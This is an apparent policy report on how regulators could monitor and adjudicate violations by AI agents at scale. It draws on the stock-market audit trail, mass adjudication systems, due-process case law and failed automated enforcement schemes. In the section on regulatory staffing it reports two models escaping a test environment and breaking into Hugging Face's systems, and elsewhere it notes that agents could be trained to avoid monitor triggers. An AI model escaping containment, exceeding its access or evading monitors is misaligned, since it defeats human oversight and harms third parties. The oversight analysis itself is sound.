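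### How US regulators watch the stock market

Stock exchanges faced machine-speed activity long before AI agents, and the US regulators' response is the nearest thing to a working model. Regulators once sent brokers questions about their trades on blue paper forms, which were followed by an electronic version in the late 1980s. Later, settlements with the SEC required the brokers' association and a group of options exchanges to build their own audit trails. According to the SEC, piecing together an order that crossed several markets was still slow and prone to error. In 2012 the SEC required the exchanges and FINRA to create a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). They reported that it was fully in place in July 2024.

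The CAT links records much as investigators of AI agents would need to. When a broker receives an order, passes it to another firm, changes it or cancels it, each event gets an identifier. The database links these identifiers under a single number, so an investigator can follow an order from start to finish. This is possible because every firm reports the same kinds of event in a standard format. No such standard exists yet for AI agents, and one that covered both insurance charges and misdirected emails would be much harder to write.

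The planners expected the CAT to handle about 58 billion records a day. In 2024 it took in 154 trillion events, or roughly 611 billion per trading day. The SEC estimated in 2016 that running the system would cost about $55.8 million a year, but the initial budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. After a round of savings, the 2026 budget was about $156 million. Storage and computing are a large part of that. Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026) allows $21.4 million for cloud hosting in the first quarter. XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports that the SEC approved further cuts in March 2026, including shorter data retention.

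Dividing the 2025 budget by the 2024 volume gives a cost of only about $1.60 per million events. At that rate, storing and processing the 5 million daily actions in the running example would cost about $8 a day. The true cost would be higher, since an agent's log may contain whole emails rather than a few standard fields, and the CAT budget leaves out what brokers spend on reporting. Still, the price of computing seems unlikely to stop regulators from collecting agents' logs.

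Paying for the CAT has caused more trouble than building it. In 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's order on how to divide the costs. The SEC issued a new order in March 2026, which the American Securities Association (an industry group) and others challenged within days. In a separate case in Texas, the plaintiffs dispute the SEC's authority to require the database at all. The judge put that case on hold until mid-July 2026.

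On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail. According to *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026), exchanges and brokers would report much the same data as now, but directly to the SEC or an organisation it chooses. Congress, rather than the industry, would pay for it, and annual costs would fall by more than $100 million. The proposal is open for public comment and the SEC has set no date for a final rule.

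### From billions of events to a few hundred cases

The CAT only holds the data. FINRA, which also monitors trading for most US exchanges, does much of the searching. ThinkAdvisor's *AI Will Transform Surveillance Programs Eventually* (2019) quotes a FINRA official on how the process worked before the organisation moved to more advanced AI. Analysts designed a "pattern" for each general kind of misconduct, made up of narrower scenarios. One pattern covered trades in which the buyer and seller were really the same person, and trades that two parties had secretly arranged in advance. Software searched for matches and analysts reviewed them. If the analysts couldn't find an innocent explanation for a match, FINRA opened an investigation at the firm.

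By January 2022, FINRA had moved most of its searches for market manipulation to deep learning, in which software learns from examples instead of following written rules. FINRA's *Deep Learning* (2022), an interview with two of the people responsible, describes how the team presented trading data as images that both a person and a model could read. People still reviewed everything the models flagged, and the team used their conclusions to retrain the models. The team's data scientists had three main difficulties. The volume of data was already more than 200 billion events a day, there were few known examples of some kinds of manipulation, and it was harder to tell whether a model was working without written rules to check it against.

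A monitor for AI agents would also have few examples of rare violations, but investigators could create more by running the agent in a simulation. FINRA's team constructed examples when it had too few, but it couldn't put the traders through a simulation to get them.

Very few market events lead to a referral. FINRA processed an average of 716 billion events a day in 2024, according to its *Key Statistics*, which counts somewhat more than the CAT does. That year it sent 1,369 suspected cases of market abuse to the SEC and other authorities, about one for every 130 billion events. It also brought 730 disciplinary actions of its own, many of them unrelated to surveillance. Investors sent it 11,908 complaints, so people remained an important source of leads even here.

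More data has not produced more cases. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of events more than doubled, while referrals fell by 23% and disciplinary actions by 10%. These declines don't prove that surveillance got worse, because FINRA settles many matters informally and much of the extra volume consists of automatic price quotes for options. Those quotes rose from about 9 billion on a typical day in January 2017 to 244 billion in March 2025, according to the SEC. But people decide which alerts to pursue, and there is no reason to expect the number of people to grow with the number of events.

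Watching agents across the whole economy would be harder than watching the stock market. FINRA supervises about 3,200 firms, all of which must register and report, and it looks for a limited set of offences. Almost any business can run an AI agent, and the agent might break any of thousands of rules.

### Privacy

The logs that would make agents easy to police also contain a lot about the people the agents deal with. An agent that manages an inbox records messages from customers, relatives and strangers who never agreed to deal with an AI system. A central database of these logs would let the government examine the private lives of people who aren't suspected of anything, and it would attract hackers.

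The stock market database has already faced this objection. Randall reports that the head of the American Securities Association called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". A lapse in the SEC's own handling of sensitive data strengthened the case for removing details that identify individual investors. The SEC dropped the requirement to collect social security numbers and dates of birth in 2020. It dropped the requirement to collect Americans' names and addresses in 2025, and made these changes permanent in January 2026.

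Regulators can still follow an individual's trading across brokers because the database gives each customer a code, but they have to ask a broker who the customer is. Keeping names separate from codes seems a good model for agents. Regulators could search logs that contain only codes, and obtain names when they had a specific reason. This would also protect consumers, because a personal agent with a permanent public identifier would let every shop it visits track its owner.

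Codes hide identities less well in text than in share orders. An email, for example, can identify its author even after someone removes the name. It may be safer for deployers to keep the logs and run the monitor themselves, sending the regulator only the flagged actions and a random sample to check the monitor against. The regulator would then have to trust or test the deployers' software.

### Who does the looking

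Regulators start with few people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit for advanced AI had 36 staff in July 2026. On 2 August the EU's AI Office gained powers to demand documents from leading developers, request access to their models, evaluate those models, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. A few days before Stan's report, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

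The unit's job is to examine the most capable models for large-scale risks, and nobody expects it to read the logs of an insurer's billing agent. But even if all 36 people spent eight hours a day checking flags at five minutes each, they would check 3,456 a day, well short of the 5,475 that one monitor would raise at one firm.

AI can help a small staff find more violations. In early 2025 the CMA was piloting a tool that scans bids for public contracts for signs of collusion. Such a tool can find violations that appear only when several firms' conduct is compared, so it is also relevant to pricing agents that settle into charging the same price. In the US, *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024) reports that the SEC uses machine learning to find suspicious filings and possible insider trading, and that the Environmental Protection Agency has experimented with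 software that selects facilities to inspect. In *Advancing FINRA's Mission With AI*, Robert Cook, FINRA's chief executive, describes a newer tool that summarises investors' complaints so that investigators can respond faster.

Karanicolas warns that having a human in the loop doesn't guarantee a meaningful review. He also wants agencies to be open about the systems they use, and to withhold details only where disclosure would clearly harm enforcement and that harm outweighs the public interest. Details of how agents are monitored might often meet that test, because a firm that knew exactly what triggered a monitor could train its agents to avoid triggering it.

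One FINRA case shows how badly human review can fail. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm for Trade Surveillance Failures* describes a brokerage that at times relied on one employee to review alerts about possible market manipulation. The firm later added staff and a new surveillance system but gave reviewers no written training or guidance. The new system raised more than 15 million alerts, and reviewers closed nearly all of them without meaningful review.

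FINRA didn't need to show that any of those alerts pointed to real manipulation. Its rules require firms to supervise their own trading, so neglecting the alerts was enough for a fine. A regulator with 36 staff could bring a similar case against a deployer if the law required deployers to monitor their agents and act on what they found.

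## How do existing systems decide cases by the million?

Once a monitor flags a possible violation, somebody has to decide whether it was one. If each hearing takes 30 minutes, the 500 alleged violations a day in the running example would require 250 hours of hearings, which is full-time work for about 50 adjudicators.

Several existing systems decide far more cases than that through mass adjudication, which means deciding very large numbers of similar cases by standard procedures. They handle the volume mainly by giving most cases no hearing.

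### Disability benefits

The US Social Security Administration pays benefits to people who are too ill or disabled to work. An examiner at a state agency makes the first decision, usually from medical records alone, by answering five questions in a fixed order. Is the applicant working? Is the condition severe? Is it on an official list of conditions that qualify automatically? If not, can the applicant still do their old job? If they can't, can they do any other job?

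The US Social Security Administration uses published tables to decide whether suitable jobs exist for many disability applicants, so it doesn't need new evidence about the job market in each case. The tables give an answer for many combinations of age, education, work experience and physical capacity. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the US Supreme Court allowed the agency to settle by rule whether suitable jobs exist, and to reserve hearings for facts about the applicant.

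An applicant whom the examiner turns down has 60 days to ask for a different examiner and medical team to reconsider the case. After a second refusal, the applicant has another 60 days to ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. These judges work for the agency but decide cases independently. An applicant who loses there can still go to an appeals council and then to the federal courts.

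In the year to September 2025, the system completed 2.36 million first decisions, 605,000 reconsiderations and 395,000 hearings, according to the Social Security Administration's *FY27 Limitation on Administrative Expenses*. State agencies finished 276 cases per year of staff time, or one every 7.5 hours, and hearing offices finished 83, or one every 25 hours. These figures include support staff and paid leave, so a judge spends much less than 25 hours on a case. At the hearing offices' rate, one year's violations in the running example would occupy about 2,200 people.

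Applicants wait far longer than the work takes. Someone who went through all three stages at the average pace would wait about two years. The approval rate at hearings is 58.3%, according to Chronicle Legal's *Social Security Disability ALJ Statistics & Approval Rates*, which uses the agency's public data. Examiners may have been right to deny some of the claims that were later approved, because a condition can get worse in two years and applicants often bring new evidence.

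### Camera penalties

Traffic penalties take much less work because the law has removed most of what people could argue about. London's councils and its transport authority use cameras to enforce bus lanes, banned turns and some parking rules. An official checks the images, and the authority posts a penalty notice to the vehicle's registered owner, who usually has to pay no matter who was driving. The authority doesn't have to prove anyone's mental state, and the images supply nearly all the evidence.

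An owner who pays quickly gets half off. An owner who objects can write to the authority and then appeal to an independent adjudicator. If the owner does nothing, the penalty goes up by half, and the authority can register it as a debt and send bailiffs. London's authorities issued more than eight million parking and traffic penalties in the year to March 2024, including those from wardens on foot, and fewer than 1% reached an adjudicator. Owners win a large share of these appeals, sometimes because the authority chooses not to defend the penalty.

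### Copyright claims and content removals

YouTube lets software make the first decision alone. Film studios, record companies and other rights holders supply copies of their works to YouTube's Content ID system, which compares new videos with those copies. When it finds a match, it does whatever the rights holder chose in advance, such as blocking the video or diverting its advertising revenue. In its transparency report for the first half of 2021, YouTube counted 722 million claims, more than 99% of them automatic.

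A user who disputes a claim must first persuade the rights holder that made it, which has 30 days to respond and can refuse. If the user appeals, the rights holder must either drop the claim or file a formal removal request under US copyright law. The user can answer that request with a counter-notice, and YouTube then restores the video unless the rights holder goes to court. Users disputed only about 0.5% of the claims in that half-year, but roughly 2.2 million of those disputes (60%) ended in their favour.

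Content ID costs little to run, partly because an interested party decides the cases. The EU's Digital Services Act sets stricter rules for content removals in general. All but small platforms must give users at least six months to complain, free of charge, and may not leave the decision entirely to software. A user who is still unhappy can go to an independent dispute body.

### The Medicare backlog

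Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people and some disabled people, shows the danger of letting detection grow faster than adjudication. Its contractors process over a billion bills a year, mostly by software. A hospital that disagrees with a refusal can ask the contractor to look again, then ask a second contractor, then request a hearing before an administrative law judge, and then go to an appeals council and finally the federal courts. Appeals generally follow that order, according to *Medicare Fee-For-Service* (2016), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The hearing stage has a 90-day limit, according to HHS, the US health department. In 2009 it took 95 days on average.

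Then the government stepped up its audits. Among other measures, it hired outside firms to find bills that Medicare should not have paid and gave them a share of the money they recovered. Appeals at the hearing level rose from 41,733 in 2010 to 432,534 in 2014. The law firm King & Spalding reports that GAO attributed the growth mainly to the extra checking. In November 2017, the Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals had about 530,000 appeals waiting and 92 judges with support teams, or nearly 5,800 appeals per judge.

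Hospitals had money tied up in these appeals, and in 2014 the American Hospital Association and three hospital groups sued. *American Hospital Association v. Azar*, a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, recounts what followed. The trial judge first declined to intervene, but an appeals court sent the case back. In 2016 the judge ordered HHS to clear the backlog in stages by the end of 2020. The appeals court, citing Kant's maxim that "ought implies can", reversed that order because the judge had not decided whether HHS could lawfully comply.

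Congress made compliance possible in March 2018 by providing $182.3 million, and HHS forecast that it could clear the backlog in four years. On 1 November 2018, the judge ordered HHS to meet that forecast. From a starting point of 426,594 appeals, HHS had to cut the backlog by 19% by the end of fiscal year 2019, 49% by the end of fiscal year 2020 and 75% by the end of fiscal year 2021, and eliminate it by the end of fiscal year 2022.

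Much of the money went to hiring judges. HFMA's *Is the Medicare Appeals Backlog Finally Breaking?* (2021) describes a plan to raise their number from 90 to 170, enough to decide nearly 188,000 appeals a year. That is about 1,100 per judge, or an hour and 40 minutes for each appeal. In September 2022 the American Hospital Association (2022) reported that 19,802 appeals remained and that HHS no longer expected to clear them on time. HHS eventually cut the backlog by 99.84%, to a little more than 600 appeals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *HHS got rid of most of Medicare appeal backlog*.

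The average wait peaked at 1,430 days in 2020, well after the order, probably because judges were finally reaching the oldest cases. HHS reports that the average is now about 70 days.

More judges alone would not have cleared the backlog. If appeals had kept arriving at the 2014 rate, even 170 judges would have fallen behind by more than 240,000 appeals a year. But only 8,083 new appeals arrived in one quarter of 2021, according to RevCycleIntelligence's *HHS Removes 79% of Medicare Appeals Backlog, On Track for FY 2022*, and just 288 of them arose from the outside auditors' work. HHS had told the court that it had already significantly reformed those audits. A regulator that installs a monitor for AI agents should also expect more cases than it can decide, and may have to limit how many flags it pursues.

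Settlements removed many appeals early on. In 2014 the government offered hospitals 68% of the value of one common type of disputed claim. About 2,000 hospitals accepted, which resolved more than 300,000 claims.

From 2014, HHS also let a provider with at least 250 disputed claims ask a judge to decide a random sample of them and apply the result to the rest. In principle, one proceeding could replace thousands of hearings, but hardly any providers chose this option. In the 2021 quarter that RevCycleIntelligence describes, the judges' office disposed of 26,232 appeals in the ordinary way. The breakdown lists another 162 removed by combining similar cases, 62 by assisted settlement, and none by sampling.

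A provider that agreed to sampling gave up its individual hearings and accepted the risk of an unlucky draw, while one that wanted quick money could settle. An AI deployer would have similar reasons to refuse a sample unless the law required one or made individual hearings costly. (Medicare also uses samples to recover overpayments, and there the provider has no such choice.)

### Cheap first decisions and expensive hearings

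All four systems apply standard rules, make a first decision with little effort and treat silence as acceptance. They save careful attention for the few cases that somebody contests.

| System | First decision | If nobody objects | How many go further | Who wins then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | State examiner, 7.5 staff hours | The refusal stands | 395,000 hearings, against 2.36 million first decisions | Applicants, 58% of the time |
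| London traffic and parking | Camera or warden | The penalty rises by half and can become a debt | Under 1% reach an adjudicator | Owners, in a large share of appeals |
| Medicare payments | Mostly software | The refusal stands | About 32,000 hearing requests a year at the 2021 rate, against over a billion bills | Appellants, at least in part, in 39% of appeals that judges decided in 2024 |
| YouTube copyright claims | Software | The claim stands | 0.5% | Users, 60% of the time |

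The Medicare success rate comes from the Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals' *Decision Statistics* (2025) and leaves out the 22% of appeals that judges dismissed.

A low rate of objections doesn't prove that the first decisions are right. People who object often win, though they probably have stronger cases than those who stay silent. Those who stay silent may not understand the notice, or may decide that the money isn't worth the effort. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026), in *The New Due Process*, describe an extreme example of this silence in US state courts, where banks, debt buyers and landlords use lawyers to sue individuals who have none. Many defendants never respond, so the plaintiff wins by default. Marcus and colleagues consider the resulting rate of error "constitutionally intolerable".

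The staff time a system needs depends largely on the share of cases that people contest. Suppose the firm in the running example contested 1% of its 500 alleged violations a day, and each hearing took as much staff time as a disability hearing. The hearings would take 125 staff hours a day. If the firm contested every violation, they would take 12,500 hours.

### Checking decisions by making them again

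Appeals are a poor guide to how often a system makes mistakes, because the people who appeal aren't typical. An agency can learn more by picking finished cases at random and having a second adjudicator decide each one without seeing the first result. If the two disagree on 80 files out of 1,000, then in about 8% of cases the outcome depends on who decides. The agency can then look for the offices or types of case that cause the disagreement. Agreement doesn't prove that a decision was right, since both adjudicators may have made the same mistake.

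The law professor Jerry Mashaw argued for this kind of quality control in *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974). US courts had recently given people who lost welfare benefits more rights to a hearing. Mashaw thought accuracy also depended on managers who monitored the whole system and kept improving it. Marcus and colleagues now want courts to treat such management as part of the constitutional right to fair procedure.

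According to Chronicle Legal, the approval rates of individual disability judges range from under 40% to over 90%. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the applicants they see. Giving the same files to several judges would show how much of it comes from the judges themselves.

Quality programmes can also fail. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2020) examined more than 500,000 cases from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on veterans' benefits. The Board selected draft decisions at random and sent them to an elite team of lawyers, who corrected legal errors before the decisions went out. Random selection made the reviewed cases similar, on average, to the others, so if the reviews had worked, the courts above the Board should have found fewer faults in the reviewed decisions. Those decisions fared no better in the higher courts than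 the rest.

Ames and colleagues conclude that the Board used the programme to satisfy Congress and other overseers by appearing accurate. The finding is stronger evidence against this form of review than against Mashaw's idea, because the lawyers started from a finished draft instead of deciding the case afresh. But it does suggest that an agency shouldn't be the only judge of its own accuracy. Ames and colleagues recommend combining internal management with pressure from courts and the people the decisions affect.

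Regulators of AI agents would need this check even more if they used software to make the first decisions. Software would probably be more consistent than 1,150 disability judges, but it could repeat the same mistake in every similar case. Re-deciding 20 of the 500 daily findings by hand, at 30 minutes each, would take ten hours of work a day and should expose a common mistake fairly quickly.

### Deciding similar cases together

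An agency can also save time by letting one decision settle many cases. Sant'Ambrogio and Zimmerman found in *Inside the Agency Class Action* that most US agencies don't do this. More than 70 agencies have rules for grouping cases, but very few use them, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). The Yale Journal on Regulation reports that the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, commissioned a longer study from Sant'Ambrogio and Zimmerman and adopted recommendations from it.

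Sant'Ambrogio and Zimmerman examine three exceptions: class actions over employment discrimination, the grouping of Medicare appeals, and the programme that compensates people for vaccine injuries. The vaccine programme received about 5,000 claims that vaccines had caused autism in children. Its adjudicators heard the general scientific evidence through six test cases, so they didn't have to hear the same experts in every case. They rejected the claim in all six.

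Britain's tax tribunal does something similar. It can choose a lead case, pause the others that raise the same issues, and apply the result to them. A party to a paused case then has 28 days to argue that the result shouldn't apply. The UK government's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) attributes the rise in tax cases completed in 2025/26 mainly to rulings in lead cases. British tribunals as a whole still received more cases than they completed, and the number of open cases grew by 16% to 860,000.

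Grouping cases becomes unfair when it binds people who had no say. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), a US appeals court considered rules for mass arbitration, in which large numbers of customers bring similar claims before a private arbitrator. Decisions in three test cases governed the claims of all the other customers, who had no notice of those cases and no part in them. The rules also gave claimants no right to demand evidence and favoured the defendant on appeal. The court found that this combination systematically favoured the defendant, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Legal Systems Can Avoid the Pitfalls of Mass Arbitration* (2026) explains.

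That objection is much weaker when the test cases bind the firm that runs the agents. The insurer would be the defendant in every case, with its own lawyers and a right to appeal. If a dozen defects caused the year's 182,500 violations, a tribunal could hear five cases for each defect. At 25 staff hours per case, that would take 1,500 hours, compared with more than 4.5 million to hear every violation separately. The insurer could still try to show that a particular charge had a different cause. Customers are in a weaker position, because a test case that the regulator loses could hurt their claims for refunds.

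### What would work for AI agents

Standard rules should transfer well wherever a log establishes the facts. Software could compare the time of a cancellation with the time of a charge and propose a finding in less than a second. Whether a sales message was misleading would be harder for software to judge, and a rule that requires intent would be a poor fit for any of these systems. In mixed cases, a regulator could follow the approach in *Heckler v. Campbell* and settle a general question once, such as whether a particular warning is clear enough, leaving only the facts of each sale in dispute.

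Default outcomes would also be fairer to a firm than to a tenant facing eviction. A firm whose agents take millions of actions can afford a lawyer, so if it doesn't respond to an allegation, it probably has no good defense.

However, such a firm might answer every allegation, because AI has made objections easy to write. Australia's Fair Work Commission, which hears disputes between workers and employers, estimates that claims have risen by 70% in three years and attributes part of the increase to generative AI. Howell (2026), in *Generative AI Spam Clogs the Paths to Justice*, reports that the AI-written claims tend to be longer, leave out key facts and take more time to process. Those claims come from individuals, whereas a deployer could have an agent draft 500 objections a day, each with its own plausible argument, and the regulator would have to read them.

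Howell suggests charging a fee for AI-generated filings and refunding it if the tribunal accepts the case. The fee might keep out a dismissed worker with a good claim and no savings, but it seems reasonable for a large firm. At £20 per objection, contesting every violation in the running example would cost the firm £3.65 million a year before refunds for successful objections.

Most of these systems were designed for separate people with separate facts, and that design is the hardest part to adapt. Deciding the insurer's wrongful charges one at a time could produce 182,500 correct findings without fixing the fault that caused the charges. The insurer might come to treat the penalties as a running cost, as a delivery company can treat parking tickets.

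Online platforms do more about repeat violations. US copyright law shields them from damages over users' uploads only if they have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts, and YouTube can close a channel that receives three copyright strikes within 90 days. A regulator using this approach for AI agents would have to count strikes against the deployer or the defect that caused the violations, because a deployer can replace one copy of an agent with another in seconds.

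## What hearing is owed before a penalty is imposed?

Camera fines and automatic refusals are cheap to administer because so few people get a hearing. The US Constitution limits how far a regulator can go in dispensing with hearings, because it forbids the government to take anyone's property without "due process of law". The amount of process required depends on what is at stake, and for some penalties the defendant can also insist on a jury.

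### What a hearing is worth

The general test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge was receiving disability benefits when a state agency sent him a questionnaire. After considering his answers and reports from two medical sources, the agency told him that he seemed to have recovered and invited him to respond. He objected in writing, but his payments stopped without a hearing. The Court held that it was enough to offer him a hearing afterwards, with back pay if he won.

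The Court weighed three factors. The first was Eldridge's interest in the money. The second was the risk that the existing procedure would reach the wrong result, along with how much an extra safeguard would probably help. The third was the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard. The Court thought a disabled worker would usually be in less desperate need than someone on welfare, who was already entitled to a hearing before payments stopped. It also thought a hearing would add little when the evidence was mostly doctors' reports.

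A large deployer would have a weak claim to a hearing on each violation. Suppose a regulator fines the firm in the running example $200 per violation, and 5% of the regulator's findings are wrong. A hearing that caught every mistake would save the firm an average of $10 per case, much less than the hearing would cost. The firm can wait for a refund, and an official can review its logs, like medical reports, without a hearing. Under *Mathews*, the regulator would probably only need to show the firm the evidence, give reasons and consider a written reply.

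The calculation changes if many findings depend on the same question. If a dozen defects caused the year's violations, a mistake about whether one of them breaks the law would affect about 15,000 findings and cost the firm about $3 million. That would easily justify several days of hearings with expert witnesses.

Consumers need more protection on small penalties. Suppose a personal agent claims a student discount for an owner who isn't a student, and the owner gets a $200 penalty, which might be a week's food. The owner may have no idea what the agent did, whereas the disability claimant in Mathews v. Eldridge knew his own medical condition and could see the agency's file. A chance to reply in writing doesn't help the owner much if the agent's supplier holds the only log. The most valuable safeguard may be an order for the supplier to hand over that log, which costs much less than a hearing.

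### The right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in federal civil cases of the kind that English common-law courts once heard. For decades, many US agencies nevertheless imposed civil penalties themselves. The SEC, for example, accused the investment adviser George Jarkesy of fraud and, in its final order, imposed a $300,000 penalty on him and his firm.

In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that George Jarkesy was entitled to a jury when the SEC sought a civil penalty against him for securities fraud. The remedy mattered most, because traditionally only a court of law could order a payment meant to punish or deter rather than to compensate. The Court also relied on the close resemblance between securities fraud and common-law fraud.

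The Court kept an exception for "public rights", which include taxes, immigration and public benefits, so the government can decide millions of disability and Medicare claims without juries. The Court also distinguished a 1977 case that let an agency penalise employers under workplace safety rules, because those rules had no common-law equivalent. An insurer accused of deceiving its customers would therefore have a stronger claim to a jury than one accused of keeping its logs in the wrong format. The Seventh Amendment doesn't bind the states, so a state regulator would have to check its state's constitution.

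Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling could endanger more than 200 statutes. Its first big test at the Supreme Court involved the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies. In 2024 the FCC penalised four mobile carriers for failing to protect customers' location data. The penalties ranged from $12 million for Sprint to about $80 million for T-Mobile. The carriers paid and then challenged the penalties, and the appeals courts disagreed about whether the FCC's procedure was constitutional.

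On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's penalty procedure by eight votes to one. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the FCC won because its orders were not binding. The Seventh Amendment doesn't say when a jury must hear the case, so an agency can make the first findings if a jury can later decide everything afresh. A company that refuses to pay the FCC owes nothing unless the Justice Department sues within five years and proves the case from the beginning. In the meantime, the unpaid penalty accrues no interest, and the FCC can't hold it against the company in other proceedings.

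The carriers had paid more than $100 million because they believed they had to. Justice Thomas agreed with the majority about the Seventh Amendment but dissented because the majority gave the carriers no relief.

### What remains of fast penalties

A London driver who ignores a camera penalty soon owes 50% more, but a US company can ignore an FCC penalty until it is sued, which may never happen. A commentary in Reason, *CJ Roberts Agrees with AT&T and Verizon, But Rules For FCC*, predicts that carriers will stop paying and that the FCC won't have the resources to take them all to court. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine is less pessimistic about the agency's position. Its *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026) points out that a long investigation, published findings and the threat of a trial still give companies good reasons to settle.

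The ruling is a problem for any plan to send a deployer 500 automatic penalties a day. If the firm ignored them all, the Justice Department would have 182,500 unpaid orders a year to prove. Such a plan also couldn't safely copy London's surcharge, because the court upheld the FCC's procedure partly because it had no penalty for not paying.

But 182,500 orders don't necessarily require 182,500 trials. The government could bring one lawsuit for each defect and have a jury hear the evidence once. A judge can also decide without a jury if the parties don't dispute any important fact, which should happen fairly often when both sides have the same log. The decision therefore favours a few large cases over many small ones. It also gives more control to the Justice Department, whose priorities may differ from those of the agency that found the violations.

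Congress could instead let each defendant choose between the agency and a court. The Congressional Research Service thinks the 2026 decision gives this idea some support, and some members of Congress have proposed it. A firm with a minor violation might well choose the agency to save on legal fees. An order to stop or repair an agent is a different kind of remedy, which courts traditionally granted without a jury.

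European law gives officials more room to impose penalties themselves. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds the UK, guarantees a fair hearing before an independent tribunal to anyone facing a criminal charge. The European Court of Human Rights counts many administrative fines as criminal for this purpose, including one for a minor driving offence in *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984). But it lets officials impose such fines first, provided the person can then take the whole case to a court. In *Menarini v. Italy* (2011), it accepted this arrangement for a €6 million competition fine. No jury is required, and a fine can become final if the person fined doesn't appeal.

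### Four systems that punished the wrong people

Australia's Robodebt scheme tried to recover welfare overpayments by comparing the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave a total for the year, so the scheme often divided the total evenly. Under this method, someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, would be recorded as earning A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. They would appear to have concealed A$13,000 while on benefits, even though they had reported everything correctly.

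The Robodebt scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), so people had to find payslips several years old to prove they owed nothing. Mortgage Business reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. It recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily (2023).

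Appeals worked for the individuals who brought them. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected income averaging in many cases. But each decision settled only one person's debt, and the government kept averaging other people's incomes until November 2019. Undoing the damage took a class action, settled in 2020, and a decision to reduce every averaged debt to zero.

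Michigan's unemployment agency made some of the same mistakes with MiDAS, a system it began using in October 2013. When an employer's records didn't match a worker's claim, the software sent the worker a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. The software could treat a missing reply as evidence of fraud. The worker then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

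A later state review covered almost two years of MiDAS decisions. In about 40,000 cases the software alone had found fraud, and 85% of those findings were wrong. In about 22,600 others, a person had played some part, and 44% were wrong, which is still an error rate no court would accept. The second group may have contained different kinds of cases, so the difference between the rates doesn't measure how much the people helped.

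In England and Wales, the Single Justice Procedure lets one magistrate decide minor criminal cases from written evidence, and many defendants never reply. Several train companies used it to prosecute passengers for fare evasion under an 1889 Act, although the procedure didn't cover offences under that Act. In August 2024 the chief magistrate declared the convictions in six test cases void, in a ruling that affected about 74,000 more. Many of the passengers had probably travelled without a valid ticket. A lawyer could have found the legal mistake by checking one file against the statute, whereas hearings about what each passenger did would not have revealed it.

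The Post Office scandal is the most troubling of the four because the defendants had access to ordinary criminal courts. Between 1999 and 2015, prosecutors won more than 900 convictions of people who ran local post offices, using evidence from Horizon, an accounting system with faults that could make money appear to be missing. Some defendants pleaded guilty to avoid a more serious charge, and some went to prison. Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions by statute in 2024.

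English law made Horizon hard to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer's output had to show that the computer was working properly. After Parliament repealed that requirement, courts presumed the computer was working unless the defendant could point to evidence that it wasn't. But the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the records of Horizon's faults, and the Post Office failed to disclose them to many defendants. Without access to those records, defendants had little chance of rebutting the presumption, even with a hearing.

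A large deployer of AI agents would usually be in the opposite position to the postmasters, because it would hold the logs that the regulator needed. A consumer accused based on a supplier's log would be much closer to the postmasters' position. It seems reasonable for courts to presume that simple logging software recorded the time of a payment correctly, at least when an outsider can check that nobody has altered the entry. They shouldn't extend that presumption to an AI monitor's conclusion that the payment was unlawful.

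### One speed limit, 52 programs

Even perfect records don't settle how many penalties to impose. Shay, Hartzog and colleagues tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013) by asking 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of a speed limit. The programmers were computer science students at the US military academy at West Point, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They had two weeks and worked from the same data, recorded by the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius during a commute of about an hour.

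Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* recounts that some students' programs issued no speeding tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. The students had to decide whether a driver who stayed over the limit for a while had committed one offence or many. At one reading per second, a minute of speeding could mean one ticket or 60. They also had to decide how much leeway to allow. On hills, the car sometimes exceeded the limit even with its cruise control set exactly to it.

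One group of students worked from a detailed specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had reviewed, which reduced the differences between their programs but did not eliminate them. The students had no legal training, but hiring lawyers might not solve the problem. *Cod(e)ifying The Law* (Escher et al.) reports preliminary results from a later experiment, which found considerable variation in how legal experts and programmers understood and encoded a statute.

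A regulator that automates penalties makes law when it writes the program. If the insurer's agent retries a declined card four times, the regulator has to decide whether that counts as one wrongful charge or five. It should publish that decision and let firms challenge it before issuing any penalties, because the program may have applied it thousands of times by the time a case reaches a tribunal.

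### Is complete enforcement unjust?

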